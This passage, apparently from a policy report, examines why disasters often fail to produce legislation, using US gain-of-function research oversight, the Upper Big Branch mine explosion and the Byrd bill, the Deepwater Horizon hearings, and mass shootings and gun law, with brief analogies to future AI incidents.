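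In early 2023, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended closing that gap. It wanted reviewers to consider what an experiment might produce, even when the starting organism was not a potential pandemic pathogen. It also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and surveillance.

In May 2024, the White House science office issued a policy that combined two previously separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. One covered "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work that someone could misuse, and the other covered enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy followed the board in defining an enhanced pathogen by the result of the experiment, regardless of the starting organism. Institutions had a year to prepare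 before the policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

### The 2025 order and its replacement policy

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and a suspension of such work in the United States until a new policy was ready. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 oversight policy.

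Agencies began suspending projects well before they had new rules to apply. An NIH notice of June 18 gave institutions until June 30 to review all their projects and report any that met the definition (Elliott, 2025). Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The replacement policy was due on September 2, 2025, but the science office approved it more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaces the 2024 policy and earlier ones going back to 2012. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit government-wide prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

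The ban on funding covers research with any of seven outcomes, if the outcome could lead to "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas the older dual-use policies applied only to listed agents.

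Research that might produce one of those outcomes goes through several steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal could qualify and certifies the answer in writing.
2. If it could, a committee at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits before the proposal goes to a funding agency.
3. If the agency is considering paying for it, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes.
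4. A single federal review board makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides.

The board may audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which researchers declare that their work raises no such concern. Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Researchers who discover that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

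Agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the board and until November 17 to send guidance to institutions, which have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the federal guidance and the review system are in place, so some researchers will have waited more than a year and a half to learn whether they can resume their work.

### The bill that stayed in the Senate

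Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, tried to establish a review board by law. He negotiated the Risky Research Review Act with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Senate homeland security committee. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act* records the committee's 8–1 vote for the bill in September 2024. The bill never reached a Senate floor vote and lapsed when that Congress ended.

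Paul and Peters introduced it again in March 2025, after Paul had become chairman. The committee voted 11–2 in favor, with three Democrats joining all eight Republicans (Kilbride, *Business Meeting on July 30, 2025*, 2025). The bill went on the Senate calendar in September 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Risky Research Review Act*, 2025). By January 2026 neither chamber had voted on it, and the House version was still in committee. It will lapse again in January 2027 unless it passes first.

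The bill required an independent board to approve high-risk research before agencies could fund it. Under the 2026 policy, the agencies that fund the research also establish the board, which only makes recommendations.

The bill's history suggests that disagreement about the origin did not make legislation impossible. Senators from both parties supported it. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2024 and Republicans from January 2025, but neither party's leaders brought it to a vote. Without a recorded vote or a public explanation, it is hard to tell whether they expected a filibuster, listened to universities' objections or had other priorities.

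### What binds privately funded research

Both the bill and the 2026 policy work through federal funding, so they have much less effect on a company or foundation that pays for its own experiments. The policy states in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would require further legislation. It only "strongly encourages" laboratories without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may affect their eligibility for grants and contracts later. A university that receives federal life-science money must also look for such research among its privately funded projects and report it to its main funding agency every year.

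Trump's order had called for a strategy on research conducted without federal funding, and for a proposal to Congress where the government lacked the necessary powers. Both were due by November 1, 2025. In July 2026, the new policy still left it to a working group to "explore" possible legislation.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress put into statute, requires any laboratory that holds certain listed pathogens and toxins to register and accept inspections, regardless of who funds its research. In 2021 the government added to the list viruses that researchers make by inserting disease-causing features of the original SARS virus into the COVID-19 virus. The change was binding and addressed a risk that the pandemic had made prominent, but it covered only a narrow class of experiments.

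Experiments that Boston University researchers reported in 2022 fell outside such lists. The researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the resulting virus killed 80 percent of infected mice. By that measure it was less deadly than the early strain, which killed all the mice infected with it. When NIH asked why it had not been consulted, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need NIH's permission. The university did need approval from Boston's public health commission, because the city has its own rules for high-containment laboratories.

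States can go further. In 2023, Florida banned research likely to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funds it. But a company can do the same work in another state.

NIH has also proposed, in an August 2026 draft, to extend its laboratory safety guidelines, which now cover genetic engineering, to all biohazards (NIH 2026). The existing guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH support for genetic engineering work, including their privately funded projects, but not independent companies.

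### Researchers' objections

Many scientists who oppose the 2026 policy accept that some experiments are too dangerous to perform. They object mainly to its breadth and vagueness. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the wording will complicate the rules. One is the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longstanding advocate of stricter oversight. He told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, considers the policy an attempt to discourage infectious disease research in general.

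The ban's wording is grounds for concern because reasonable reviewers could disagree about which experiments it covers. Whether an experiment is banned depends on whether it could have serious consequences for society, and a footnote adds that its possible medical benefits should count in that judgment. A researcher who guesses wrong could lose federal funding for five years, so researchers will probably avoid borderline work.

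Officials have already applied the idea broadly enough to suspend tuberculosis projects. Tuberculosis kills huge numbers of people, and drug-resistant strains are a serious problem. But it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Scientists need to study how the bacterium becomes resistant so they can develop better treatments.

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, warned that ending the banned research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infectious disease experts raised similar concerns about preparedness in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*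 (Martonicz, 2026).

The government's partial answer is that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products, and that in an emergency agencies can ask the review board for a decision within 30 days. These provisions help a company that is already making a vaccine more than a scientist doing basic research whose medical value may become clear only years later.

### Acting on a possibility

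Governments can justify regulating laboratories without proving that COVID-19 came from one. Leaks do happen, as in 2004, when researchers caught SARS in a Beijing laboratory and passed it to other people. A leak could be as deadly as COVID-19, which the WHO estimated caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the chance that a research accident caused the pandemic was 21 percent, the average in the expert survey, the expected toll from that cause was about 3 million deaths, and even a 2 percent chance would put it at 300,000.

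This is a strong argument for some kind of oversight, and officials acted on it before and after the pandemic. The 2017 framework, the advisory board's recommendations and the 2024 policy all treated a future accident as a serious risk without assuming that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The argument is much less useful for choosing a rule, because the calculation leaves out how much a particular American restriction would reduce the chance of a leak and how many lives the lost research might have saved.

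Different kinds of leak also call for different rules. If a researcher caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats, a ban on altering viruses would not have prevented it, but better protective equipment or less sampling might have. If the virus came from the wildlife trade, many scientists would want more sampling, to find dangerous animal viruses before they spread. Compromise is difficult because the two sides disagree about whether sampling reduces the risk of an outbreak or adds to it. In 2021, the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million program to sample animals for dangerous viruses, then shut it down in 2023 after critics warned that the search could itself start an outbreak.

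Politicians made compromise harder by linking the rules to blame. In the 2025 order, the White House accused the Biden administration of recklessness and wrote that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk" of research without adequate safeguards. Some coverage then focused on that premise. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* described the lab-leak theory as a way to rationalize the order. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from the biosecurity organization NTI, judged the measures more on their merits, welcoming several but warning that the order also threatened crucial research.

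In a YouGov poll of March 2023, 66 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Democrats, thought it definitely or probably true that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, so public disbelief in a leak cannot explain the lack of a statute. But people who believed this did not necessarily demand a law about American laboratories, and few voters follow the details of research grants, while the scientists and universities that such a law would burden follow them closely. Presidents could also change the rules through grant conditions, which made a difficult vote in Congress seem less necessary.

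The dispute over the origin therefore explains why the rules kept changing better than it explains why there is no law. It gave each administration a reason to distrust its predecessor's policy and gave opponents an easy way to attack new restrictions. A similar problem could follow an AI incident if investigators cannot tell whether a model's training, its operator or an attacker was responsible.

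China's response shows that a government can regulate several possible causes without admitting to any of them. Its legislature, where the government had no opposition party to persuade, banned the trade in most wild land animals for food in February 2020 and passed a biosecurity law that covers laboratories that October. Officials meanwhile continued to reject the laboratory hypothesis.

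## Blame placed on one company: the Upper Big Branch mine explosion

The argument over where COVID-19 came from got in the way of a law, but Congress can also fail to pass one when investigators agree on the cause of a disaster. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators and an independent state panel agreed on how it happened and held the mine's owner, Massey Energy, mainly responsible. Massey's chief executive eventually went to prison, but Congress never passed the mine safety bill its members wrote in response.

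### How blaming one company can protect the rules

Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform*, place rival explanations of a crisis on a range. At one end, the crisis is an act of God, an isolated incident or somebody else's fault. At the other, it is a symptom of deeper problems, which implies that policy should change. In a 2009 article with Allan McConnell, they separated the fight over who is to blame from the one over whether policy should change. A government or company can be blamed for a crisis and still get its way on policy.

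Blaming a single company makes lasting safety reform less likely. If people see the company as a rogue, punishing it looks like a complete remedy. Its competitors can condemn it without risk to themselves and cite their own records as proof that the existing rules work. Legislators can express anger without voting for anything that affects other employers in their districts. The regulator, which may have missed the hazard, also has a reason to keep attention on the company. Blame can even narrow to one employee, as when Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car after the death in 2018.

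The political scientist Christopher Hood divides people in disputes over blame into "blame makers" and "blame takers", terms that Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) also use. An organization can be both. After a mine explosion, the regulator investigates the company, but the public also wants to know why the regulator left the mine open.

A weakness of the rogue-company argument is that inspectors and penalties exist mostly for companies that would not behave well without them. If a rogue company operates for years under the regulator's supervision, enforcement has failed at its main job, even if other companies behave well.

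### The explosion

The explosion happened at about 3:02 p.m. on Easter Monday and was the deadliest in an American coal mine in forty years. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) interviewed 269 people and tested thousands of pieces of physical evidence. It concluded that the explosion began with a small amount of methane, a flammable gas that seeps from coal and the surrounding rock.

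The miners were using a longwall shearer, a machine whose rotating drums cut coal along a wide underground face. The mine's roof plan required two rows of extra supports at one end of the face, but the company had installed only one. Part of the roof fell and restricted the airflow that should have carried methane away. Two of the shearer's cutting bits had worn flat, and seven of its water-spray nozzles were missing. The worn bits probably left streaks of hot metal on the sandstone, the weak sprays failed to cool them, and the methane caught fire.

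A miner switched off the shearer, and the crew nearby began to leave. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of methane and set off a small explosion. It would have stayed small if the mine had been clean. Operators are supposed to clear away coal dust and cover what is left with rock dust, usually crushed limestone, which does not burn. At Upper Big Branch, coal dust had built up for weeks and months with far too little rock dust on it. The coal dust caught fire and carried the explosion through the mine, killing men as far as 5,000 feet from where the explosion started.

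The physical hazards behind the explosion were already illegal, because federal law required adequate ventilation, working sprays and rock dust. The open question for Congress was why nobody had made the company obey the law.

### Massey's account

Massey published its own report in June 2011. According to Claims Journal (2011), Massey concluded that "a massive inundation of natural gas" had caused the explosion, that the company could not have prevented it, and that the federal investigation was flawed. In Deborah Stone's terms, Massey told a story of an accident of nature, while the investigators told one of negligence and, in places, deliberate deception.

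MSHA had publicly disputed the gas theory since at least January 2011, when it showed slides against it at a briefing (Berkes, 2011, *Feds Illustrate Likely Cause of Upper Big Branch Mine Blast*, NPR). In June, an MSHA official told another briefing that the company could have prevented the coal dust explosion (Insurance Journal, 2011). According to the agency's final report, the path of the flame, the pressures and the small amount of methane found before and after the explosion did not fit a huge release of gas. Gas had burst from the mine floor in 2003 and 2004, but both releases were small and dispersed within days.

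MSHA had an interest in blaming the company, since its own inspectors had failed to prevent the disaster. The state panel's investigation is a useful check on MSHA's account. Governor Joe Manchin asked Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA, to lead the panel. In *Upper Big Branch*, McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011) found that MSHA had not used all the tools it had and that the state's mine safety office had also failed. They agreed with MSHA on the physical cause. Some details will stay uncertain, because the blast destroyed evidence and eighteen company officials refused to testify, but no government investigation accepted Massey's version.

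Alpha Natural Resources completed its $7 billion takeover of Massey two days before Massey's report came out. Alpha had little reason to defend the old management, and other mining companies could criticize Massey without offending a competitor they still had to deal with.

### Why the mine stayed open

Massey worked to hide the mine's condition. Staff on the surface illegally warned miners underground when inspectors arrived so that crews could fix or conceal problems. Managers recorded some hazards in a private production book but left them out of the book they were legally required to show inspectors. Miners were afraid of losing their jobs if they complained, and MSHA received no complaints about conditions underground for about four years. In 2009 the mine had twice as many accidents as the company reported.

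Representative George Miller, a California Democrat, said in a House debate that inspectors recorded 515 violations at Upper Big Branch in 2009 and issued 54 orders withdrawing miners, more than at any other American mine (Congressional Record, 2010).

The Mine Act of 1977 gave MSHA a power meant for mines like Upper Big Branch. The agency can notify an operator that it has a "pattern of violations", meaning repeated violations that could contribute significantly to a serious hazard. After that, each new serious violation an inspector finds leads to an order to withdraw miners from the affected area. The operator then loses production, which hurts it more than a modest fine would.

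The agency hardly ever tried to use this power. An audit by the Labor Department Office of Inspector General, *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010), traced the failure to 1977. MSHA took almost thirteen years to write the regulations, while mining companies and unions argued over them. The 1990 regulations added restrictions that were not in the statute. For the next seventeen years, district offices applied their own interpretations and put no mine into pattern status. In 2007 headquarters introduced a scoring system, which the auditors found complex and unreliable. The system produced one notice, in 2008, which MSHA did not enforce after a review commission modified some of the citations behind it.

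A citation did not count toward a pattern of violations while the company was appealing it, according to ProPublica's *Lack of Leadership by Mine Safety Regulators Put Miners at Risk*. This restriction especially helped companies with good lawyers, and Miller accused Massey of appealing indiscriminately to take advantage of it. MSHA had also at times limited how many potential offenders each district would monitor. The inspector general's office later told the Senate that the limit might have excluded ten mines for reasons unrelated to safety.

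A computer program that missed eight citations also kept Upper Big Branch off a list of mines due for a warning. Joseph Main, the head of MSHA, said the error had no effect on the disaster. In Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010), he pointed out that the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65 percent without a warning. He may be right that a warning would have changed little, but his evidence also casts doubt on the system. A mine could improve its score enough to avoid the sanction and still be full of coal dust, especially if its managers knew when inspectors were coming.

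MSHA's internal review found that inspectors had missed some of the problems that caused the explosion, and attributed this to inexperience, poor training and supervision, and budget cuts under President George W. Bush (WFAE, 2012). The inspector general's audit shows that budget cuts cannot be the whole explanation. Under administrations of both parties, MSHA had not used the pattern sanction against any mine in the country, so the sanction's failure had little to do with Massey.

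### The Byrd bill

House Democrats first tried to strengthen both mine safety law and the law that covers most other American workplaces, which gave employers with no interest in coal a reason to fight the bill. The House Education and Labor Committee's *H.R. 5663* (2010) records a 30–17 committee vote for it in July. The bill did not reach the House floor before the November elections, in which Republicans won control of the House starting in January.

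On December 3, Miller introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 6495, without the provisions on other workplaces. It took its name from Robert C. Byrd, the West Virginia senator who had died in June, and exempted most surface mines. Its main provisions were:

- Pattern status: MSHA would withdraw miners from a mine with a pattern of violations or accidents, without first having to warn the operator. It could order specific repairs, training or staffing before letting them return, and would inspect the mine eight times a year. To leave pattern status, the mine would need a year of much better results.
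- Criminal law: disabling safety equipment such as methane detectors would become a felony. Directors and officers could face charges for knowingly authorizing policies that led to violations.
- Investigations: MSHA could issue subpoenas during ordinary inspections and investigations, where existing law allowed them only for public hearings. An independent panel would also investigate any accident that killed three or more people.
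- Protection for miners: a company that retaliated against a miner for raising a safety concern would pay at least $10,000, and miners could refuse unsafe work.

The House voted on December 8 under suspension of the rules, which requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill failed 214 to 193, 58 votes short, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 616*. All but one of the votes in favor came from Democrats, while 166 Republicans and 27 Democrats voted against. The same 214 votes would have passed the bill under a special rule, which requires only a majority. A news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists described the loss as mostly symbolic and gave the bill little chance in the Senate, so Democratic leaders may have thought a second vote would waste scarce time at the end of a Congress.

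Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, led opposition to the bill. He argued that Congress should wait until investigators had finished, that MSHA was already reforming the pattern system, and that Democrats had rushed out the bill without consulting Republicans. He also objected to putting punishment before prevention. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, said the bill would hurt mines operating in good faith and could make most infractions crimes.

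Speakers on both sides blamed a minority of companies. Guthrie wanted stiff penalties for "bad actors". Miller accused a small number of owners of gaming the system. He named two coal companies, Patriot and CONSOL, whose chief executives had written to thank him for including them in drafting the bill, though he did not claim that they supported all of it. Nick Rahall, the Democrat whose district included the mine, asked colleagues not to "paint the coal industry with too broad a brush". Massey had just announced that its chief executive, Don Blankenship, would retire. Rahall warned that "another Voldemort will rise" and that Blankenship's departure would not solve the problem.

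Both parties used the rogue-company argument, Democrats to call for stronger enforcement and Republicans to call for punishing the guilty companies and leaving the others alone. The argument let opponents vote against the bill without defending Massey, but party loyalty and the two-thirds requirement better explain the bill's defeat.

Campaign donations may also have influenced the vote. MapLight's *Democrats Voting Against Mine Safety Bill Took More Money from Mine Owners* found that members who voted no had received an average of $2,587 from mining and manufacturing interests and $225 from mining unions. Those are small sums for a congressional campaign, and companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

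The opponents were right that MSHA could repair the pattern system itself, and it later did. Their request to wait seems harder to defend, because the need for subpoenas and protection against retaliation did not depend on exactly how the methane ignited, and the state and federal reports were both out by the end of 2011. Democrats reintroduced versions of the Byrd bill in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017, but Republicans, who controlled the House throughout those years, never brought one to a vote.

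### Why Congress acted after Sago

Congress had moved much faster four years earlier. In January 2006, twelve miners died after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia. Most had survived the blast but ran out of breathable air before rescuers reached them. A fire at the Aracoma mine killed two more later that month, and an explosion at the Darby mine in Kentucky killed five in May. The Senate passed the MINER Act without opposition, the House passed it 381 to 37, and President Bush signed it on June 15.

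Three different companies owned the three mines, so the deaths were hard to blame on one company. The act also required things that few people opposed: emergency plans, more breathing equipment underground, better communication with trapped miners, and rescue teams that could arrive within an hour. The main mining trade association supported it. Companies had to buy equipment, but their executives faced little more risk of prison. Capito recalled that after Sago, West Virginia's members of Congress from both parties had met in Byrd's office to agree on what to do.

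The content of a mine safety bill seems at least as important to its passage as where people put the blame, though there are only three bills to compare. After a collapse at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in 2007 and a failed rescue attempt killed nine people, House Democrats wrote a bill to strengthen enforcement and penalties. It passed the House by 214 to 199 in January 2008, under a veto threat from Bush, and died in the Senate. The enforcement bill that followed Upper Big Branch also failed. The bill that became law was the rescue bill that followed Sago, where nobody could single out one company.

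### What came instead

The government punished Massey fairly heavily by the standards of mine safety. MSHA issued 369 citations and orders and $10.8 million in penalties, according to *MSHA points to 'corporate culture' as UBB blast cause* (Schmidt, 2011). In December 2011 Alpha, which had bought Massey, agreed to a $209 million settlement with federal prosecutors, who in return would not charge the company. The settlement covered payments to the families, safety improvements, a research fund, and fines that Massey's mines already owed. It came to about 3 percent of what Alpha had paid for Massey.

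Prosecutors could still charge individuals, and they worked their way up the company. They won convictions against the mine's security chief, its superintendent and the president of another group of Massey mines. A grand jury indicted Blankenship in November 2014, but not for causing the explosion. A year later a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of felony charges that included lying to investors. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. After his release he ran for the Senate in 2018 and lost the Republican primary.

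MSHA meanwhile issued an emergency rule in September 2010 requiring more rock dust in parts of underground coal mines, and made it permanent the next year. It also announced new criteria that September for identifying repeat offenders, according to the Labor Department's *MSHA announces tougher POV provisions, responds to OIG audit*, and in April 2011 it put two mines into pattern-of-violations status. The more important change came in 2013, when a new rule let MSHA count citations still under appeal and ended the requirement to warn an operator first, removing the two restrictions that had done most to make the sanction useless.

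Congress did pass one measure in July 2010, as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. It requires publicly traded mining companies to report serious violations, withdrawal orders and deaths to their investors. In a 2017 article, Hans Christensen and other accounting researchers compared mines covered by the requirement with mines outside it and found that citations and injuries fell at the covered mines. Most of the information was already on MSHA's website, but managers apparently cared more about it once investors saw it in financial reports.

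| Gap exposed at Upper Big Branch | Byrd bill | Binding federal change by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies could delay the pattern sanction through appeals | New pattern system in statute | MSHA rule, 2013 |
| Too little rock dust | Higher standard in statute | MSHA rules, 2010 and 2011 |
| Weak criminal penalties | New felonies and more liability for executives | None |
| Limited subpoena power | Subpoenas for inspections and investigations | None |
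| Miners afraid to report hazards | Larger penalties for retaliation | None |

West Virginia passed its own law in 2012 that increased penalties for warning a mine about an inspection. The law also required drug tests for miners, although investigators had not blamed drugs for the explosion.

The agency's rules addressed two causes of the disaster and outlasted the Obama administration, which wrote them, so Upper Big Branch led to more reform than the defeat of the Byrd bill suggests. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to 8 in 2016. Most of the drop reflects the absence of another disaster like Upper Big Branch, which killed 29 people, and the number of coal jobs also fell by roughly 40 percent. But even excluding those 29 deaths, deaths fell faster than employment, probably in part because enforcement improved.

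Enforcement can also weaken without any change to the statute. Early in 2025 the Trump administration planned to end the leases on more than thirty MSHA offices, but later reversed many of the closures. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the administration sought to cut the agency's funding by about a tenth. In July 2025 MSHA proposed to stop its district managers from requiring extra safety measures in a mine's ventilation and roof control plans. Upper Big Branch had violated both kinds of plan. After the explosion, Congress gave MSHA no new powers that could make up for fewer inspectors.

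### The oil executives in June 2010

Two weeks after the mine explosion, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig working for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. On June 15, a House subcommittee questioned the head of BP America alongside executives from ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The other four companies' executives said they would not have drilled the well the way BP did. If that was true, the spill gave Congress no evidence about the safety of the rest of the industry.

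Democrats on the subcommittee had compared the companies' spill response plans. The plans were nearly identical because the same contractor had prepared them. Several discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. BP's competitors were no better prepared than BP to contain a leak from one of their own wells.

In January 2011 the presidential commission on the spill traced the blowout to poor risk management by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, which worked for companies throughout the industry. It rejected the idea that a single rogue company was to blame, concluding that the causes were systemic and that a similar accident could happen again without major reform.

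The commission had much stronger evidence about BP's well than about other companies' wells, because it investigated only BP's in detail. A federal judge later found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67 percent of the fault, with 30 percent for Transocean and 3 percent for Halliburton. BP could be much more to blame than its contractors for this spill while other companies ran similar risks. Investigators would have to examine those companies' wells, plans and records to find out. The opinion of a competitor's chief executive is poor evidence either way. Regulators would face the same problem after an AI accident if rival developers insisted their systems were safer but had trained and tested them in much the same way as the one that failed.

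### When one company really is worse

Sometimes one rogue company is largely to blame for a disaster. Few mines kept hazards out of their official books, and none had as many withdrawal orders in 2009 as Upper Big Branch. Treating Massey as a typical coal company would have been unfair to its competitors and could have led Congress to impose needless costs on well-run mines. In such a case, the sensible response is to take action against the worst company and the people who ran it.

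Blame can also help to establish who was responsible, Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2010). Andrew Massey, a professor of politics who reviewed the book, notes Hood's further point that fear of blame discourages people from bending safety rules. Executives who have seen a chief executive go to prison may watch what happens underground more closely, while a general rule may have little effect on someone who expects his company to pay the fine.

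Massey's history suggests that fining a company may not be enough. Two men died in 2006 at the Aracoma mine, which belonged to a Massey subsidiary. In December 2008, the subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay $4.2 million in fines and penalties. Upper Big Branch exploded sixteen months later. The later prosecutions of individuals may have worked better, but their effect is hard to isolate because coal production was falling and inspections were getting tougher at the same time.

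Prosecution also depends on the laws that Congress declined to change. Prosecutors need documents and witnesses, which are easier to get if investigators can issue subpoenas and miners can talk without losing their jobs. They also need penalties that executives fear. Blankenship faced up to 30 years in prison if convicted on every charge, mostly because of what he had allegedly told investors. The maximum sentence for conspiring to break mine safety standards was one year.

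## Party division: mass shootings and gun law in the United States

Party loyalty helped defeat the mine safety bill of 2010, even though both parties agreed that Massey had broken the law. On guns, the parties disagree about much more, including whether a massacre is a reason to tighten or loosen the law. Mass shootings also recur, so researchers can compare dozens of them instead of relying on one disaster.

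### How one event strengthens both sides

When a mass shooting happens, people have usually made up their minds about guns long before. Supporters of gun control see more proof that guns are too easy to get, while many gun owners see a reason to carry one and expect politicians to try to restrict guns. By contrast, neither party had much of a position on oil tankers when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and Congress unanimously passed the oil spill law that followed.

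A 2019 study by David Barney and Brian Schaffner, which surveyed the same people over time, found that after a shooting nearby, Democrats became more supportive of gun control and Republicans less so. The economists Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight estimated that Americans bought about 3 million extra guns in the months after the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, when new restrictions looked likely. According to UCLA Anderson Review, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have passed "Second Amendment sanctuary" resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun laws.

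The political scientist Keith Krehbiel's theory of "pivotal politics" explains why no law may pass even when both sides grow stronger. If the 100 senators are ranked from the one who wants the strictest gun laws to the one who wants the loosest, a stricter bill needs the support of the 60th senator, because it takes 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A looser bill also needs 60 votes, counted from the other end, so it needs the support of the 41st. If current law lies between what those two senators want, neither kind of bill can pass.

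A shooting that pushed every senator toward stricter law could move the 60th senator far enough for a bill to pass. But if it pushes the two parties apart, the gap between the 41st and 60th senators widens, and current law becomes harder to change. Divided government has a similar effect, because each party can block the other's bills from the chamber or presidency it holds. The same would happen after an AI accident if the parties had already taken opposing positions on AI.

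### What state legislatures do after a shooting

The states offer a better test of this than Congress, which seldom votes on guns. In *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin collected more than 20,000 gun bills and roughly 3,200 enacted laws from all fifty states between 1989 and 2014. They compared what each state did in the year after a mass shooting with what it did in other years and what other states did in the same year. Because nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting, the differences should mostly reflect the effect of the shootings.

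A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state the following year by about 15 percent, and by more if the press covered it heavily. Mass shootings cause well under 1 percent of American gun deaths, but per death they had about 80 times as much effect on the number of bills introduced as ordinary gun homicides.

The effect of mass shootings on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the state legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a shooting. In states with Democratic legislatures, shootings had no significant effect on enacted laws. The doubling was from a low base, since the average state passed only about two and a half gun laws of any kind a year, but most people expect a disaster to lead to stricter laws, not looser ones.

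Legislators who loosen the law after a shooting usually argue that an armed bystander or teacher could have stopped it. In June 2022, three weeks after the Uvalde school shooting, Ohio's governor signed a bill that cut the training school employees need before they can carry guns at work. Poliquin gives the example of Texas, which let people carry handguns without a license in 2021, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. The Texas legislature meets only every other year, so the 2021 session was its first regular one after the attack. But other Republican states were passing similar laws without having had a recent massacre, so the El Paso shooting may have had little to do with the Texas law.

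Other counts are more favorable to gun control. A Washington Post analysis of data from the research organization RAND, summarized by the National Criminal Justice Association, found that states passed far more gun-control laws in the year or two after high-profile shootings. It counted 165 state laws passed since Sandy Hook that restricted gun rights and 39 that expanded them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that 16 states and the District of Columbia passed new gun-control laws in the year after Sandy Hook and the cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, four times the earlier rate.

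Both findings can be right. Luca and colleagues compared legislation in states that had a mass shooting with legislation in other states that year. Sandy Hook was in Connecticut, but New York and Maryland also tightened their laws because of it. A comparison between states counts those laws as part of the baseline, so it measures the national effect of a famous shooting badly, though it works well for the local effect of a typical one.

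### Do individual legislators change their minds?

Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, studied votes instead of laws. They scored 14,585 state legislators each year on how restrictive their votes on guns were, using a gun-control group's ratings of more than 15,000 state bills from 2011 to 2022. They compared legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with those who never had one. They counted only shootings that killed at least four victims in a public place and were unconnected to other crimes, such as gang violence.

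Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the average change was close to zero. The estimate was precise enough to rule out shifts larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. School shootings and shootings with nine or more deaths made no detectable difference either, and legislators in neither party shifted. Affected districts also didn't start electing different kinds of legislators.

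One of the best-known exceptions also looks weaker on inspection. John McKinney, the Republican leader in the Connecticut Senate, represented Newtown, the site of the Sandy Hook shooting, and helped negotiate the state's strict new gun law. His score moved sharply toward gun control, from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.972 in 2012. But the shooting happened on December 14, 2012, so most of the votes used to calculate his 2012 score presumably came before it. Chen and Kappelman found that the scores of legislators with no shooting in their districts often changed as much as his.

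The researchers also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had had mass shootings. One Republican recalled party leaders warning that each tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. The researchers could not confirm the story but found that the legislator posted nothing about a gun proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

The study has the same limitation as the earlier one, since comparing districts would not reveal the effect of a shooting that moved legislators all over the country. It also covers only bills that reached a vote. A legislature can pass stricter laws without any member changing position if its leaders schedule votes on bills they used to hold back. That would fit with Luca and colleagues' finding that shootings lead to more bills, and with the importance of which party sets the agenda.

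### What voters want and how they vote

Opinion polls suggest that nearly all Americans support a gun measure that Congress has not passed. Gallup found in 2022 that 92 percent of Americans, including 90 percent of Republicans, favored background checks for all gun sales. These checks search for criminal convictions and other facts that bar someone from owning a gun, and federal law requires them only when the seller is a licensed dealer.

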